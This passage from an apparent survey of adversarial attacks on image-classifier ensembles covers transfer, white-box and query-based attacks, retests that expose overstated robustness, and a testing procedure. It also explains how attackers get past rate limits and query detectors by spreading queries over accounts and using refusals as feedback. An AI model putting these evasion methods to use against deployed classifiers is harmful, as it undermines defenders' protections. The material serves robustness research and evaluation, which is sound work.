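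The advantage shrinks as the attacker learns more. When the attacker trained a surrogate on the system's answers, a 12-member ensemble lowered the success rate of transferred examples from 72.24% to 60.24% at ε = 0.05. When the attacker knew every member, a greedy attack perturbed the image against one member after another until enough of them failed. With a tight limit on the total change, only 7.4% of the examples fooled a majority vote of 22 models. With a looser limit, 71.8% did, and they fooled 18 of the 22 members on average.

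Meng and colleagues point out that these stronger examples took 34 seconds each to make and were heavily distorted, and that a detector caught 89.8% of the white-box examples in an MNIST test. But 34 seconds is little time for an attacker, and the greedy attack was built from a weak one-step method. The detection result is even less reassuring, because the greedy attack made no attempt to avoid the detector. The detector was also adapted from code by Feinman, whose density estimator added so little to the three-detector combination.

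Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, divided the same 72 MNIST transformations into reversible ones (shifts, flips and rotations) and the rest. An attacker can build a perturbation on a reversibly transformed image and map it back to the original. They trained 14 models on reversibly transformed digits and attacked them with examples made on an ordinary model. On average, 49.53% of the FGSM examples and 65.88% of the PGD examples transferred. Only 7.97% of the Carlini–Wagner examples did, because that attack looks for the smallest change that fools one particular model. Training on rotated or shifted images appears to leave models with many of the same weaknesses.

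They then compared the combination rules on the 14-member ensemble under PGD attacks, with the attacker knowing more each time. In the last column, the attack combines the perturbations computed on all 14 members into one, giving more weight to the members whose examples transfer best.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Attack on an ordinary model outside the ensemble | Attack on the member whose examples transfer best | Attack on all members |
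|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random member | 99.36% | 34.26% | 24.08% | 17.41% |
| Majority vote | 99.70% | 33.24% | 16.74% | 16.65% |
| Vote on each member's top two labels | 96.48% | 34.84% | 11.76% | 38.36% |
| Average probability | 99.68% | 31.54% | 15.38% | 16.97% |
| Average raw output | 99.68% | 30.62% | 10.54% | 19.23% |

No rule is reliably better than the others. Voting on the top two labels does best against the attack on all members but nearly the worst against the attack on a single member, and it loses three points when there is no attack. The attack on all members needed only about half as much total change to the image as the other two attacks, so the last two columns understate how much an attacker gains from knowing the whole ensemble.

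Liao and colleagues could not use this attack on irreversible transformations such as compression or filtering. They tested those only with examples transferred from the ordinary model, and PGD examples left accuracy at around 50%. Increasing the number of irreversible members from 14 to 56 made little difference. They conclude that the remaining robustness comes from the irreversible transformations and not from the number of models. Part of this robustness may be gradient masking, since an attacker could replace a transformation without a usable gradient with a smooth approximation, as Athalye and colleagues did with other defenses. The 50% is therefore an upper limit on accuracy under attack.

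### Choosing a member at random

Choosing one member at random for each input takes little compute, because the system runs only that member, and the attacker can't know which one it will be. How much this helps depends on how robust each member is on its own. Suppose a defender pairs an adversarially trained network that withstands white-box attacks on 45% of images with an ordinary network that withstands none, and chooses each with equal probability. The attacker can always fool the ordinary network, so the pair's accuracy under attack is at most 50%. It can't fall below 22.5%, the average of the two, and it falls that low if a single perturbation fools both networks on every image where the adversarially trained one is vulnerable. The pair may therefore do worse than the adversarially trained network alone, and a test that reports 60% accuracy for the pair must have used too weak an attack.

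Standard attacks can easily be too weak here. The usual approach is to run PGD on the members' average loss. Suppose an image has one pixel, which the attack can change by up to 8 steps. Darkening it by 5 steps fools member 1, and brightening it by 5 fools member 2. If the two losses are equally steep, their gradients cancel, PGD doesn't move the pixel, and the measured accuracy is 100%. Darkening the pixel by 8 steps would have fooled member 1 and reduced the pair's accuracy to 50%.

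*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) introduces an attack called ARC to avoid this kind of misjudgement. For linear classifiers with two classes, ARC takes the members one at a time:

1. Find the direction that fools this member with the smallest change.
2. Add enough of that direction to the current perturbation to fool the member, then rescale the result to the full budget. This works whenever the member can be fooled within the budget.
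3. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the average accuracy of the members.

In the one-pixel example, ARC darkens the pixel to fool member 1, which lowers accuracy to 50%. Brightening it for member 2 fools that member, but member 1 classifies the image correctly again, so accuracy stays at 50%, the correct figure. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also reports that specially designed attacks defeat a randomised ensemble that Pinot and colleagues proposed in 2020.

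### Combining members that are already robust

Combining models helps more reliably with adversarial training. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) treat the ensemble as one network. At each training step, they run a 7-step attack on the averaged probabilities, then update every member to make the average correct on both the clean and the perturbed image. All of their CIFAR-10 tests use ε = 8/255, and the transferred examples come from two ordinary networks attacked together.

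| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transferred attack | Accuracy under 500-step white-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 95% | 26% | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 95% | 22% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 84% | 81% | 44% |
| One adversarially trained network, about twice the size | 85% | 84% | 47% |
| Two adversarially trained separately, then averaged | not given | not given | 47% |
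| Two adversarially trained as one ensemble | 87% | 85% | 52% |

Averaging two ordinary networks gives no protection. Two networks trained separately do no better than one large network. Training them jointly adds five points against a white-box attacker, but against transferred attacks the pair is only one point ahead of the single large network.

With four jointly trained networks, the ensemble kept 49.7% accuracy under the strongest attack Grefenstette and colleagues tried, and its best member kept 43.9%. That gap slightly overstates the benefit, because the members were never trained to work alone. On clean images the ensemble was 87.6% accurate, but the members ranged from 49.0% to 79.1%, so a defender who picked a member at random instead of averaging would get only about 65%. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that members may be more confident on the images where they are robust,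 and so count for more in the average when they are right, but they didn't test this.

Zhang and colleagues add members one at a time, so that each new one can correct the mistakes of the others. They start from the ensemble's margin, which is the share of votes for the correct class minus the share for the most popular wrong class. An ensemble classifies an image correctly when its margin is positive. The aim is to make the smallest margin as large as possible over all training images x with label y and all allowed perturbations δ:

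max over ensembles of [ min over x, δ and wrong labels y′ of (votes for y − votes for y′) ]

In the earlier table, three members that never failed on the same image were always right as a group. Boosting aims for something similar by training each new member on the perturbations that most damage the ensemble so far. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best ensemble classifies every training image correctly under every perturbation if a fairly weak condition holds. With two classes, the condition is that for any weighting of the perturbed images, some available classifier does slightly better than guessing. Nobody can check this condition for neural networks, and the result covers only the training images.

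In practice they also train each new member on its own adversarial examples, because that makes training more stable. Five ResNet-18 networks built this way reached 54.42% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and 86.16% on clean images. Training five such networks together from the start gave 51.73% under attack and 82.61% on clean images, and one deeper network with slightly more parameters gave 52.32% and 82.67%. The boosted ensemble did best on both measures, but its first member alone had reached 51.92% under attack.

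Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, instead mix existing defenses, which need no further training. Their pool includes adversarially trained networks, a defense that applies random image transformations in random order, and undefended models with very different architectures. They found that attacks on one defense transferred surprisingly little to the others, and used game theory to find an approximately optimal mixture for the defender when the attacker can choose among several attacks.

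Against attacks that don't adapt to the mixture, they report being 18% more robust on CIFAR-10 and 27% more robust on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, than the best single defense they tested. A second version, designed for adaptive attacks, did better than the other ensembles they tested on both datasets. Low transfer between defenses is a good reason to mix them, but one perturbation may still fool several. Mahmood and colleagues designed an attack to find such perturbations, so the results against adaptive attackers matter more than the 18% and 27%. Mixing is most useful where one network can't learn to resist all of the attacks. In the small game that Sitawarin and colleagues solved, a single network trained on all four attacks did much better than the best random mixture of specialists.

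### What the extra models cost

An ensemble of N equally large members needs about N times the memory and computation of one. Meng and colleagues note that the members can run in parallel, so the delay depends only on the slowest, but the defender still has to pay for the hardware. Choosing one member at random for each prediction avoids most of the computation, but the defender must still keep all N members in memory.

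With equal computation, adversarially trained ensembles did better than single large networks by about 2 to 5 points in these white-box tests. The gain per added network is small. Grefenstette and colleagues measured 52% accuracy under 20-step PGD with both two and four jointly trained networks. In the boosting tests, adding four networks raised accuracy under attack by 2.5 points. Improved training can achieve as much without extra computation at prediction time. Zhang and colleagues report that, on one larger network, AWP, a better adversarial training method, raised accuracy under the same attack from 54.12% to 57.37%, and adding their own loss function raised it to 58.40%.

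The many-transformation approach has the worst balance between the defender's computation and the attacker's. On CIFAR-100, the defender runs 22 networks on every input, though almost all inputs are harmless, while an attacker who knows which networks are in the ensemble spends 34 seconds on each image they want misclassified.

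## Testing a diverse ensemble with attacks aimed at the whole

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robustness. For ensembles, this limit is often far above their true robustness, because a standard attack can fail in more ways against an ensemble than against a single network. Researchers have since retested several of the ensembles described above with better attacks, and the accuracy of some fell from around 50% to zero.

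### Why attacks on ensembles stall

PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which shrinks as the model becomes more confident. Suppose a network scores "dog" 20 points above each of the other nine classes. The other nine then have a combined probability of about 2 in 100 million. A 32-bit floating-point number can't represent a value that close to 1, so the computer stores the probability of "dog" as exactly 1. The part of the gradient that would lower the "dog" score becomes zero, and the attack no longer has a useful direction to follow.

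Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, show how to reduce this error by rescaling the scores before computing the loss. The rescaling doesn't change which class scores highest. With 100 attack steps, the rescaled loss lowered the measured accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defense from 79.1% to 40.1%. For the other 14 models, it lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 points. Saturation is therefore a minor problem for most adversarially trained networks, but it can account for about half of the accuracy claimed for a defense.

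When an ensemble averages probabilities, one member can also dominate the gradient. Suppose member A gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "car" 0.4, while member B gives "dog" 0.999 and "car" 0.001. The rate at which a member's probability responds to a change in its scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for A and 0.001 for B, so the attack mostly changes A's probabilities. Once A gives "car" a probability of 0.99, the average is still 50.45% for "dog", and the ensemble is still right. The attack now needs to move B, but it keeps pushing A, whose response rate is still ten times as high, and the tester records the image as robust. Members' gradients can also cancel, as they did in the one-pixel example of a randomly chosen pair.

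Randomness inside a defense also hides the gradient's direction, but by adding noise. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 0.1, and random changes to the image add noise with a standard deviation of 1. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and one random draw gives the correct sign 54% of the time. An attack that takes one draw per step moves most pixels almost at random. Averaging 100 draws reduces the noise to 0.1 and raises the chance of a correct sign to 84%.

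Even with a good gradient, the attack needs enough steps to reach the worst perturbation. ADP's original test did not have enough.

### Retesting ADP

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences, including three ensembles, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Tramèr had also led the work on ensemble adversarial training. Nearly all of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks, so researchers were no longer skipping this kind of test.

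One of the retested defenses was ADP, which trains ensemble members to disagree about the wrong answers. Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box PGD with ε = 0.01. Two of their other results looked odd to the retesters. At ε = 0.02, ADP scored 30.4% and beat an adversarially trained model, which scored 27.8%. That is unlikely for a method that never trains on adversarial examples. PGD also did less damage from a random starting point than from the original image, although random starts usually strengthen the attack.

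The attack settings probably explain the second result. Pang and colleagues used 10 steps of size ε/10, so each pixel could move by at most ε in total, which is just enough to get from its original value to the edge of the budget. A pixel that starts at +0.5ε can't reach −ε, because it would have to move by 1.5ε.

The retesters used the released code and weights of the strongest ensemble and changed only the attack.

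| Attack on ADP, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack (B&B) on the remaining images | 5% |
| B&B repeated a few times | 0% |

Running the same attack properly cut accuracy from 48% to 10%. Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so a tester who stopped there would have had a converged attack and still reported 10% accuracy for a model with no robustness. The Brendel & Bethge (B&B) attack found adversarial examples for the remaining images because it starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, far outside the budget, and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. Pang and colleagues had tested many attacks, but three of them were close variants of PGD, and when one of those fails the others usually fail too.

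The second ensemble, by Verma and Swami, gives each class a code of zeros and ones and trains each member to predict one digit of the code. The ensemble then predicts the class with the closest code. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031. To compute the loss, their implementation squashed each member's output to between 0 and 1, took a logarithm, applied softmax and took another logarithm, which is numerically very unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the first logarithm and used a loss based on the gap between scores, which lowered accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five starts per label, and kept any step that succeeded. This lowered accuracy to below 5%.

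The third, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. In its original test, it had 13.5% accuracy against 40 PGD steps at ε = 0.1. In the retest, 100 steps on the networks' averaged probabilities were enough to lower accuracy to 1.5%, with ε less than a third as large.

The researchers who retested these defenses don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless, and some version of them might still add robustness. They shared their results with the defenses' developers. One group didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

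### Reweighting the members during the attack

The same remedies don't fully solve the problem of a dominant member. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, designed a white-box attack that recalculates how much attention each member deserves at every step. The weight is the rate at which the ensemble's margin (its output for the correct class minus its highest output for a wrong one) responds to that member's own margin. When the ensemble averages probabilities, the weight of member m is proportional to

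wₘ = s_wrong · (1 + s_right − s_wrong)

where s_right is the member's probability for the correct class and s_wrong its highest probability for a wrong one. A member that is already wrong gets a weight of 0. In the earlier example, A starts with a weight of 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48 and B with 0.001 × 1.998 = 0.002. The attack goes for A first, as PGD would, but as soon as A is wrong all the weight moves to B.

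The attack then maximises

cross-entropy( λ · norm(Σ wₘzₘ) + (1 − λ) · norm(z̄), y )

Here zₘ are the member's raw scores, z̄ is the ensemble's output and λ sets the balance between them. The function norm divides by the margin, so B's tiny weight doesn't produce a tiny gradient. The full version also uses momentum and targets each wrong label in turn.

Yu and colleagues compared it with 500 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 for ensembles that average the probabilities of their ResNet-20 members. "Earlier result" is the accuracy that the defense's developers reported or, for TRS, that the retesters reproduced.

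| Defense | Members | Clean | Earlier result | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.9% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| ADP | 8 | 93.5% | 20.2% | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| GAL | 3 | 89.4% | 19.5% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GAL | 8 | 92.5% | 56.3% | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 92.0% | 47.4% | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.7% | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
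| TRS | 3 | 70.0% | 19.7% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| TRS | 8 | 73.0% | 23.6% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% |

The eight-member GAL ensemble shows most clearly how standard attacks can overestimate robustness. Five restarts of PGD barely changed its score, and AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness by 10 points relative to MORA, even though AutoAttack uses up to 4,900 steps per image and MORA up to 1,400. GAL pushes the members' gradients apart, which makes their average a misleading guide for an attack. The eight-member DVERGE ensemble scored only 4 points below its earlier result.

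The TRS rows are weak evidence about the original defense. Pretrained models were not available, so the retesters trained their own with the official code. Their three-member ensemble was 70.0% accurate on clean images, while *TRS* reports 86.7%. Under PGD at the same budget, *TRS* reports 50.5%, but the retrained ensemble reached only 14.0%. Either the published result is hard to reproduce or the retesters' training went wrong, and the retest doesn't show which. The ADP models don't quite match the original either, since the earlier figure for three members is 29.1%, not 48.4%, but ADP scored at or near zero in both retests.

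Summing raw scores instead of averaging probabilities made DVERGE more robust and easier to test. With three members, accuracy under MORA rose from 25.3% to 36.8%, and accuracy under PGD was within about a point of that. With eight members, accuracy under MORA rose from 55.6% to 60.5%. Majority voting was the least robust rule for DVERGE, at 22.9% with three members and 46.1% with eight. It also gave the most misleading results, with three-member ADP falling from 41.6% in the first test to 0.3%. ADP stayed below 2% even with summed scores.

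An attacker can fool an ensemble by fooling only a minority of its members. In an ensemble of eight, fooling three was often enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two when it summed scores. A test that counts how many members an example fools can therefore overstate the ensemble's robustness.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and a mistake by its testers

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere" that builds an ensemble inside one network. It stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, attaches a classifier to each of several layers, and combines the classifiers' predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

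1. For each layer, subtract its highest score, so that its favourite class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Use the third-highest remaining score for each class as the output.

The rule stops one fooled layer from deciding the answer, but it also hides useful gradients. Suppose three layers score (dog, cat) as (8, 2), (5, 4) and (1, 3), and the rule, simplified, takes the second-highest score for each class. Subtracting each layer's top score gives (0, −6), (0, −1) and (−2, 0), so the output is 0 for "dog" and −1 for "cat". An attacker who raises the first layer's "cat" score from 2 to 6 has made progress, but the output doesn't change, so the gradient for that change is zero. If the rule averaged the layers, the gradient would show the progress.

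*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* applies this idea in a retest. The testers replaced CrossMax with a plain average, built adversarial examples on that version and tested them on the real defense. They then averaged the gradient over many random draws. All attacks below had a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
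| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more draws, more steps and a margin-based loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and a second adaptive one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The test used only 100 images per dataset, so sampling could shift the final CIFAR-10 figure by about three points either way. This doesn't affect the conclusion, since the drop is about 50 points. The defense's developers had pointed out that its gradients looked meaningful to people. For example, an attack aimed at the "cat" class produced cat-like features. Robust models often have this property, but this defense shows that a model can have it with very little robustness.

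The first version of the retest contained a serious error. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the perturbation could grow by another 8/255 every time. Perturbations were up to ten times the permitted size, or nearly a third of the full pixel range. Fort found the bug, and the testers corrected their results and combined them with those of a second group that had attacked the defense independently. The defense turned out to be more robust than first reported, though far less robust than its developers had claimed.

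A low accuracy figure needs checking as much as a high one does. In the corrected retest, one script saved the adversarial images to disk, and a separate script loaded them, compared them with the originals and ran the unmodified defense. The comparison catches an oversized perturbation however the attack code works.

### A procedure for testing an ensemble

1. **Attack the combined output.** Include every component in the gradient, and replace any that blocks it with a smooth approximation. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to success. Under majority voting, for example, making a third member wrong gains nothing once two of three already agree on a wrong label.
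2. **Aim at each member.** Attack the members separately, then together with weights that change as they fail, and stop pushing members that are already wrong. Try each wrong label as a separate target.
3. **Average over randomness.** Increase the number of draws per step until accuracy stops falling. For "Ensemble everything everywhere", this took about 100. Attack images that the model misclassified in the clean test too, because a random defense may get them right on the next attempt.
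4. **Increase the steps, then the budget.** Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and try an attack that works differently from PGD. Then raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If it never does, fix the attack before reporting any number.
5. **Compare transferred, query-based and white-box results.** The white-box figure should be the lowest. Build transferred attacks on an independently trained copy of the defense as well as on undefended models. Yang and colleagues did this with copies of three, five and eight members, and DVERGE still did better than the other ensemble methods.
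6. **Test the attack.** Retrain only the model's last layer so that every image has a known adversarial example nearby, then run the attack. The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" found such examples only 60% of the time. Check the saved images with a separate script.

The procedure needs human judgement at several points. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

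### Signs of gradient masking

Readers can spot many bad tests from a paper's results alone. Athalye and colleagues listed the first three signs in the table, and the rest come from the retests.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A transferred attack does more damage than a white-box one | The white-box attacker could have used the same images | Eight-member ADP at ε = 0.02 kept 4.9% under white-box attack and 0.4% under transferred attack, as Yang and colleagues noticed |
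| Accuracy stays well above zero at a huge budget | At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey | Verma and Swami's ensemble kept nearly 40% |
| A one-step attack beats a many-step one | Extra steps should find at least as much | The one-step-trained Inception v3, when a random step came first |
| Random starts make the attack worse | They normally give it more chances | ADP |
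| Rescaling the scores changes the result | The model's answers stay the same | A later defense by Pang and others fell from 24% to 18% |
| The loss changes in spikes around an image | Small steps can't follow the slope | "Ensemble everything everywhere" |

Passing these checks is weak evidence of robustness. Verma and Swami argued that their accuracy curve showed no masking because accuracy fell rapidly towards zero as the budget grew, but it should have reached zero long before ε = 0.5. FGSM results alone are almost no evidence of robustness. In the *TRS* tests, an ensemble trained only to have perpendicular gradients had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.02 and 0% under PGD.

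### What survived

Of the four diversity methods, DVERGE kept the most accuracy in the retests without adversarial training. Its eight-member ensemble classified more than half of the images correctly at ε = 0.01, with clean accuracy above 91%, but that budget is about a third of the usual 8/255. Yu and colleagues reported that most of the ensembles they tested on CIFAR-10 had accuracy at or near zero at ε = 0.02.

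Ensembles with adversarially trained members held up better. Three DVERGE members trained this way and averaging their probabilities had an earlier robust accuracy of 45.1% at ε = 0.03, and kept 42.7% under MORA. Increasing the ensemble to eight members lowered its robust accuracy under MORA to 39.4% but raised its clean accuracy from 83.8% to 86.7%. Adversarial training didn't make majority voting easier to test. With voting, the three-member ensemble scored 59.1% in the first test but 38.2% under MORA.

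A defender who adds diversity to adversarial training should also compare the result with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combined defenses were less robust than adversarial training by itself. This happens when the training attack is too weak, as it was in one-step training.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, gives some idea of how ensembles compare with single networks. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used 29 highly ranked models from it, including ten for CIFAR-10. They describe all 29 as adversarially trained, and the architectures they name are ordinary single networks. One large network in the tests by Yu, Xu and colleagues has a RobustBench accuracy of 65.9% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 91.1%. The adversarially trained DVERGE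 ensembles are far behind, but their members are much smaller, so diversity isn't necessarily the cause. Nobody seems to have published a ranking in 2025 or 2026 that compares ensembles with single networks of equal total size under attacks designed for ensembles.

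## When the attacker can query the model

An attacker without the model's weights can still send it images and use each output to plan the next attempt. This attacker doesn't need a surrogate that resembles the target, so a defense that makes surrogates misleading may offer little protection. PubDef, for example, lost most of its accuracy after 1,000 queries per image.

### Searching with the target's own answers

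If the target returns its scores, the attacker can measure the gradient with queries. Classifier C in the toy example had weights (2, 2, −3, −0.6), and the image built on classifier A failed to fool it. An attacker who doesn't know these weights first submits the original image, which scores 0.6. Brightening each pixel in turn by 0.01 changes the score by 0.02, 0.02, −0.03 and −0.006, and FGSM needs only the signs of those changes. The sixth query submits the resulting FGSM image, (0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6), which scores −0.16, the same score an attacker who knew the weights would get.

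This method, finite differences, takes one query per pixel value for each gradient, or about 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Practical attacks therefore change many pixels at once. The NES attack adds n random noise patterns uᵢ of size σ to the whole image and averages them, weighting each by the loss it produced:

∇ₓL ≈ (1/σn) · Σ L(x + σuᵢ, y) · uᵢ

The attacker can estimate the gradient by averaging perturbation patterns, giving more weight to those that raise the loss, and then take PGD steps along the estimate. The Square attack works without a gradient estimate. It changes a random square patch of the input by the full perturbation budget, keeps the change if the loss rises, and uses smaller squares as the search continues.

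An attacker who sees only the predicted label can use HopSkipJump. It starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and uses binary search to move it towards the original until the label is about to flip. It then adds small random changes and checks which ones keep the wrong label to estimate the direction that leads away from the correct class. After a step in that direction, it moves towards the original again.

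Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, ran six query-based attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 0.05. On average, Square needed 67 queries to cause any wrong label, and NES needed 861 to cause a chosen wrong label. When the attacker could see only the predicted labels, SurFree needed 146 queries to cause any wrong label, and HopSkipJump needed 1,063 to cause a chosen one. These averages include about 50 queries that the researchers used to find out what kind of defense was in place.

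### Why diverse gradients offer little cover

In the earlier two-pixel example, the members of an ensemble had loss gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 3). An FGSM step computed on a surrogate that resembles member 2 lowers member 1's loss. An attacker who queries the ensemble sees only the combined output. If that output reflects the average loss, whose gradient is (1, 2), the attacker can nudge each pixel separately and find that brightening either one raises the average loss. Brightening both pixels raises both members' losses, so the attacker doesn't need to know that the members differ.

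There seems to be little direct evidence on how well DVERGE or TRS ensembles resist query-based attacks. For ensemble adversarial training, the closest comparison is PubDef, which also trains on adversarial examples from static models, though the comparison is imperfect.

Randomness hinders the attacker more than diversity does, because it makes the model's answers noisy. Adding random noise to the inputs restored most of the accuracy that PubDef lost to queries. However, *GenAttack* (2018), which describes a gradient-free search with a median of 804 queries per success on CIFAR-10, reports that the search copes with randomised image transformations without modification. An attacker can also use more queries to average several answers to the same image.

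### Starting from a surrogate and correcting it

Hybrid attacks use surrogates to choose perturbations and queries to test them. Suppose an attacker on classifier C starts with the image built on A. The score rises from 0.6 to 0.84, so the perturbation points the wrong way. Reversing it gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4) and a score of 0.36. The attacker then reverses the change to one pixel at a time, starting with the first, and (0.4, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4) scores −0.04, which C labels "7". This takes four queries, including one for the original image, compared with six for finite differences. The saving is small for four pixels and depends partly on which pixel the attacker tries first, but it can be much larger for an image with thousands of values.

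This correction removes much of the benefit of having gradients that differ from the surrogates' gradients. A surrogate whose gradient is opposite to the target's is useless for a plain transferred attack, but after one answer the attacker can reverse the perturbation, which makes the surrogate as informative as a perfect copy. Perpendicular gradients are a better defense because neither the perturbation nor its reverse helps, so the attacker wastes a few queries and falls back on an ordinary search. With several surrogates, the attacker can also search for the best mixture of their gradients, adjusting a handful of numbers instead of thousands.

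*Hybrid Batch Attacks* starts the search from the transferred example instead of the original image, so examples that fail to transfer still serve as starting points.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

An attacker can also use the queries to train a surrogate, as Papernot and colleagues did with Amazon's and Google's classifiers. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defenses against this attack. Its attacker uses the same method but starts with some of the target's own training images and trains a small network as the surrogate. The labelled set doubles each round, so by the fourth round an attacker who started with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images has collected 400,000 labels, and one who started with 1% of them has collected 4,000.

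The researchers then ran several attacks on the substitute and submitted the resulting images to the target. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the momentum attack, which was the most effective against an undefended network. The coded ensemble is Verma and Swami's. BUZz-8 applies a different secret transformation to the image for each of its classifiers and rejects any input on which they disagree.

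| Attacker | Undefended | ADP | Coded ensemble | BUZz-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training images, original labels, no queries | 38.4% | 38.5% | 38.1% | 89.2% |
| 1% of the images, labelled by the target | 79.3% | 73.1% | 93.3% | 99.3% |
| 25% of the images | 59.7% | 41.2% | 41.4% | 97.1% |
| 50% of the images | 42.6% | 22.7% | 28.1% | 94.7% |
| All the images | 25.9% | 14.7% | 22.9% | 92.6% |

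ADP made no difference against an attacker who didn't query the model, and it was worse than no defense against one who did. Mahmood and colleagues can't explain this, since ADP's clean accuracy was slightly higher than the undefended network's. The coded ensemble was no better than an undefended network once the attacker had a quarter of the data. Seven of the nine defenses improved accuracy by less than 25 points under every attack on CIFAR-10.

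In the first two rows, an attacker with 4,000 labels and 1% of the images did far less damage than one with all the images and no queries. The attack is therefore most dangerous where the target's training data is public or easy to imitate. It can also take many more queries than a search on a single image. At NES's rate, 400,000 queries would be enough for separate searches on about 460 images, although the substitute needs no more queries once it is trained.

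BUZz-8 scores 92.6% under attack, which is higher than its clean accuracy of 75.7%. This is possible because refusing an adversarial image counts as a success, while refusing an ordinary one lowers accuracy. Refusals also deprive the attacker of training labels, which Mahmood and colleagues think helped the defense. However, their attacker discards every refused image and doesn't try to avoid refusal. Earlier work by He and colleagues had shown how to attack a system that refuses inputs by treating refusal as another class to avoid. The 92.6% is therefore an upper limit on the defense's robustness.

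### Hiding scores and limiting rates

The usual response is to restrict queries at the system level. Sitawarin and colleagues list the main options: returning only the predicted class, limiting how often a user can query, and monitoring queries for suspicious patterns.

Hiding the scores increases the number of queries an attacker needs by less than one might expect. In tests by Feng and colleagues, causing a particular wrong label took 861 queries with scores and 948 with the more efficient of two label-only methods. Causing any wrong label took about twice as many queries without scores. The comparison is rough, because the score-based attacks limited the change to each pixel and the label-only attacks limited the total change.

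A rate limit slows the attack, but an attacker can offset this by using more accounts. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, the 861 queries for NES would take nine days from one account but only one day from nine. Limits strict enough to stop an attack that needs 67 queries would also stop many ordinary users.

### Detecting similar queries

An attacker who searches for an adversarial example by querying the model sends many near-copies of the same image, which ordinary users rarely do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed storing past queries and checking them for such near-copies. Their detector turns each image into a short vector, compares it with the 50 most similar vectors from the same account, and bans the account if they are too close on average. They reported that the detector still worked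 when the attacker disguised queries, for instance by rotating or shifting the image.

Its weakness is that it tracks queries by account. A user gets about 50 queries before a ban, so an attacker who needs 861 can open 18 accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector with one shared history for all users. The detector rounds an image's pixel values, hashes many overlapping segments and keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. It refuses a query if the new fingerprint is close enough to a stored one. It clears the history about once a day, and an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years for even the fastest attack. In tests by Feng and colleagues, all six ordinary attacks failed completely against Blacklight.

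They then built an attack that uses the refusals as feedback. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is in place, or whether there is one. For NES on CIFAR-10, the attack works as follows.

1. Choose a noise size halfway between a lower and an upper limit, and submit 20 noisy copies of the image.
2. If the system refuses too many, look for a larger size. Otherwise, look for a smaller one. Ten rounds, or 200 queries, find roughly the smallest noise that gets through.
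3. Estimate the gradient with noise of that size, and replace any refused query with a fresh random one.
4. Tune the size of each step in the same way.

The table gives the results on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The last three columns show the adapted attacks' success rates against Blacklight, against PIHA (a detector that uses a different kind of image fingerprint), and against the two combined.

| Attack | Target returns | Accounts to beat the 2019 detector | Blacklight | PIHA | Both |
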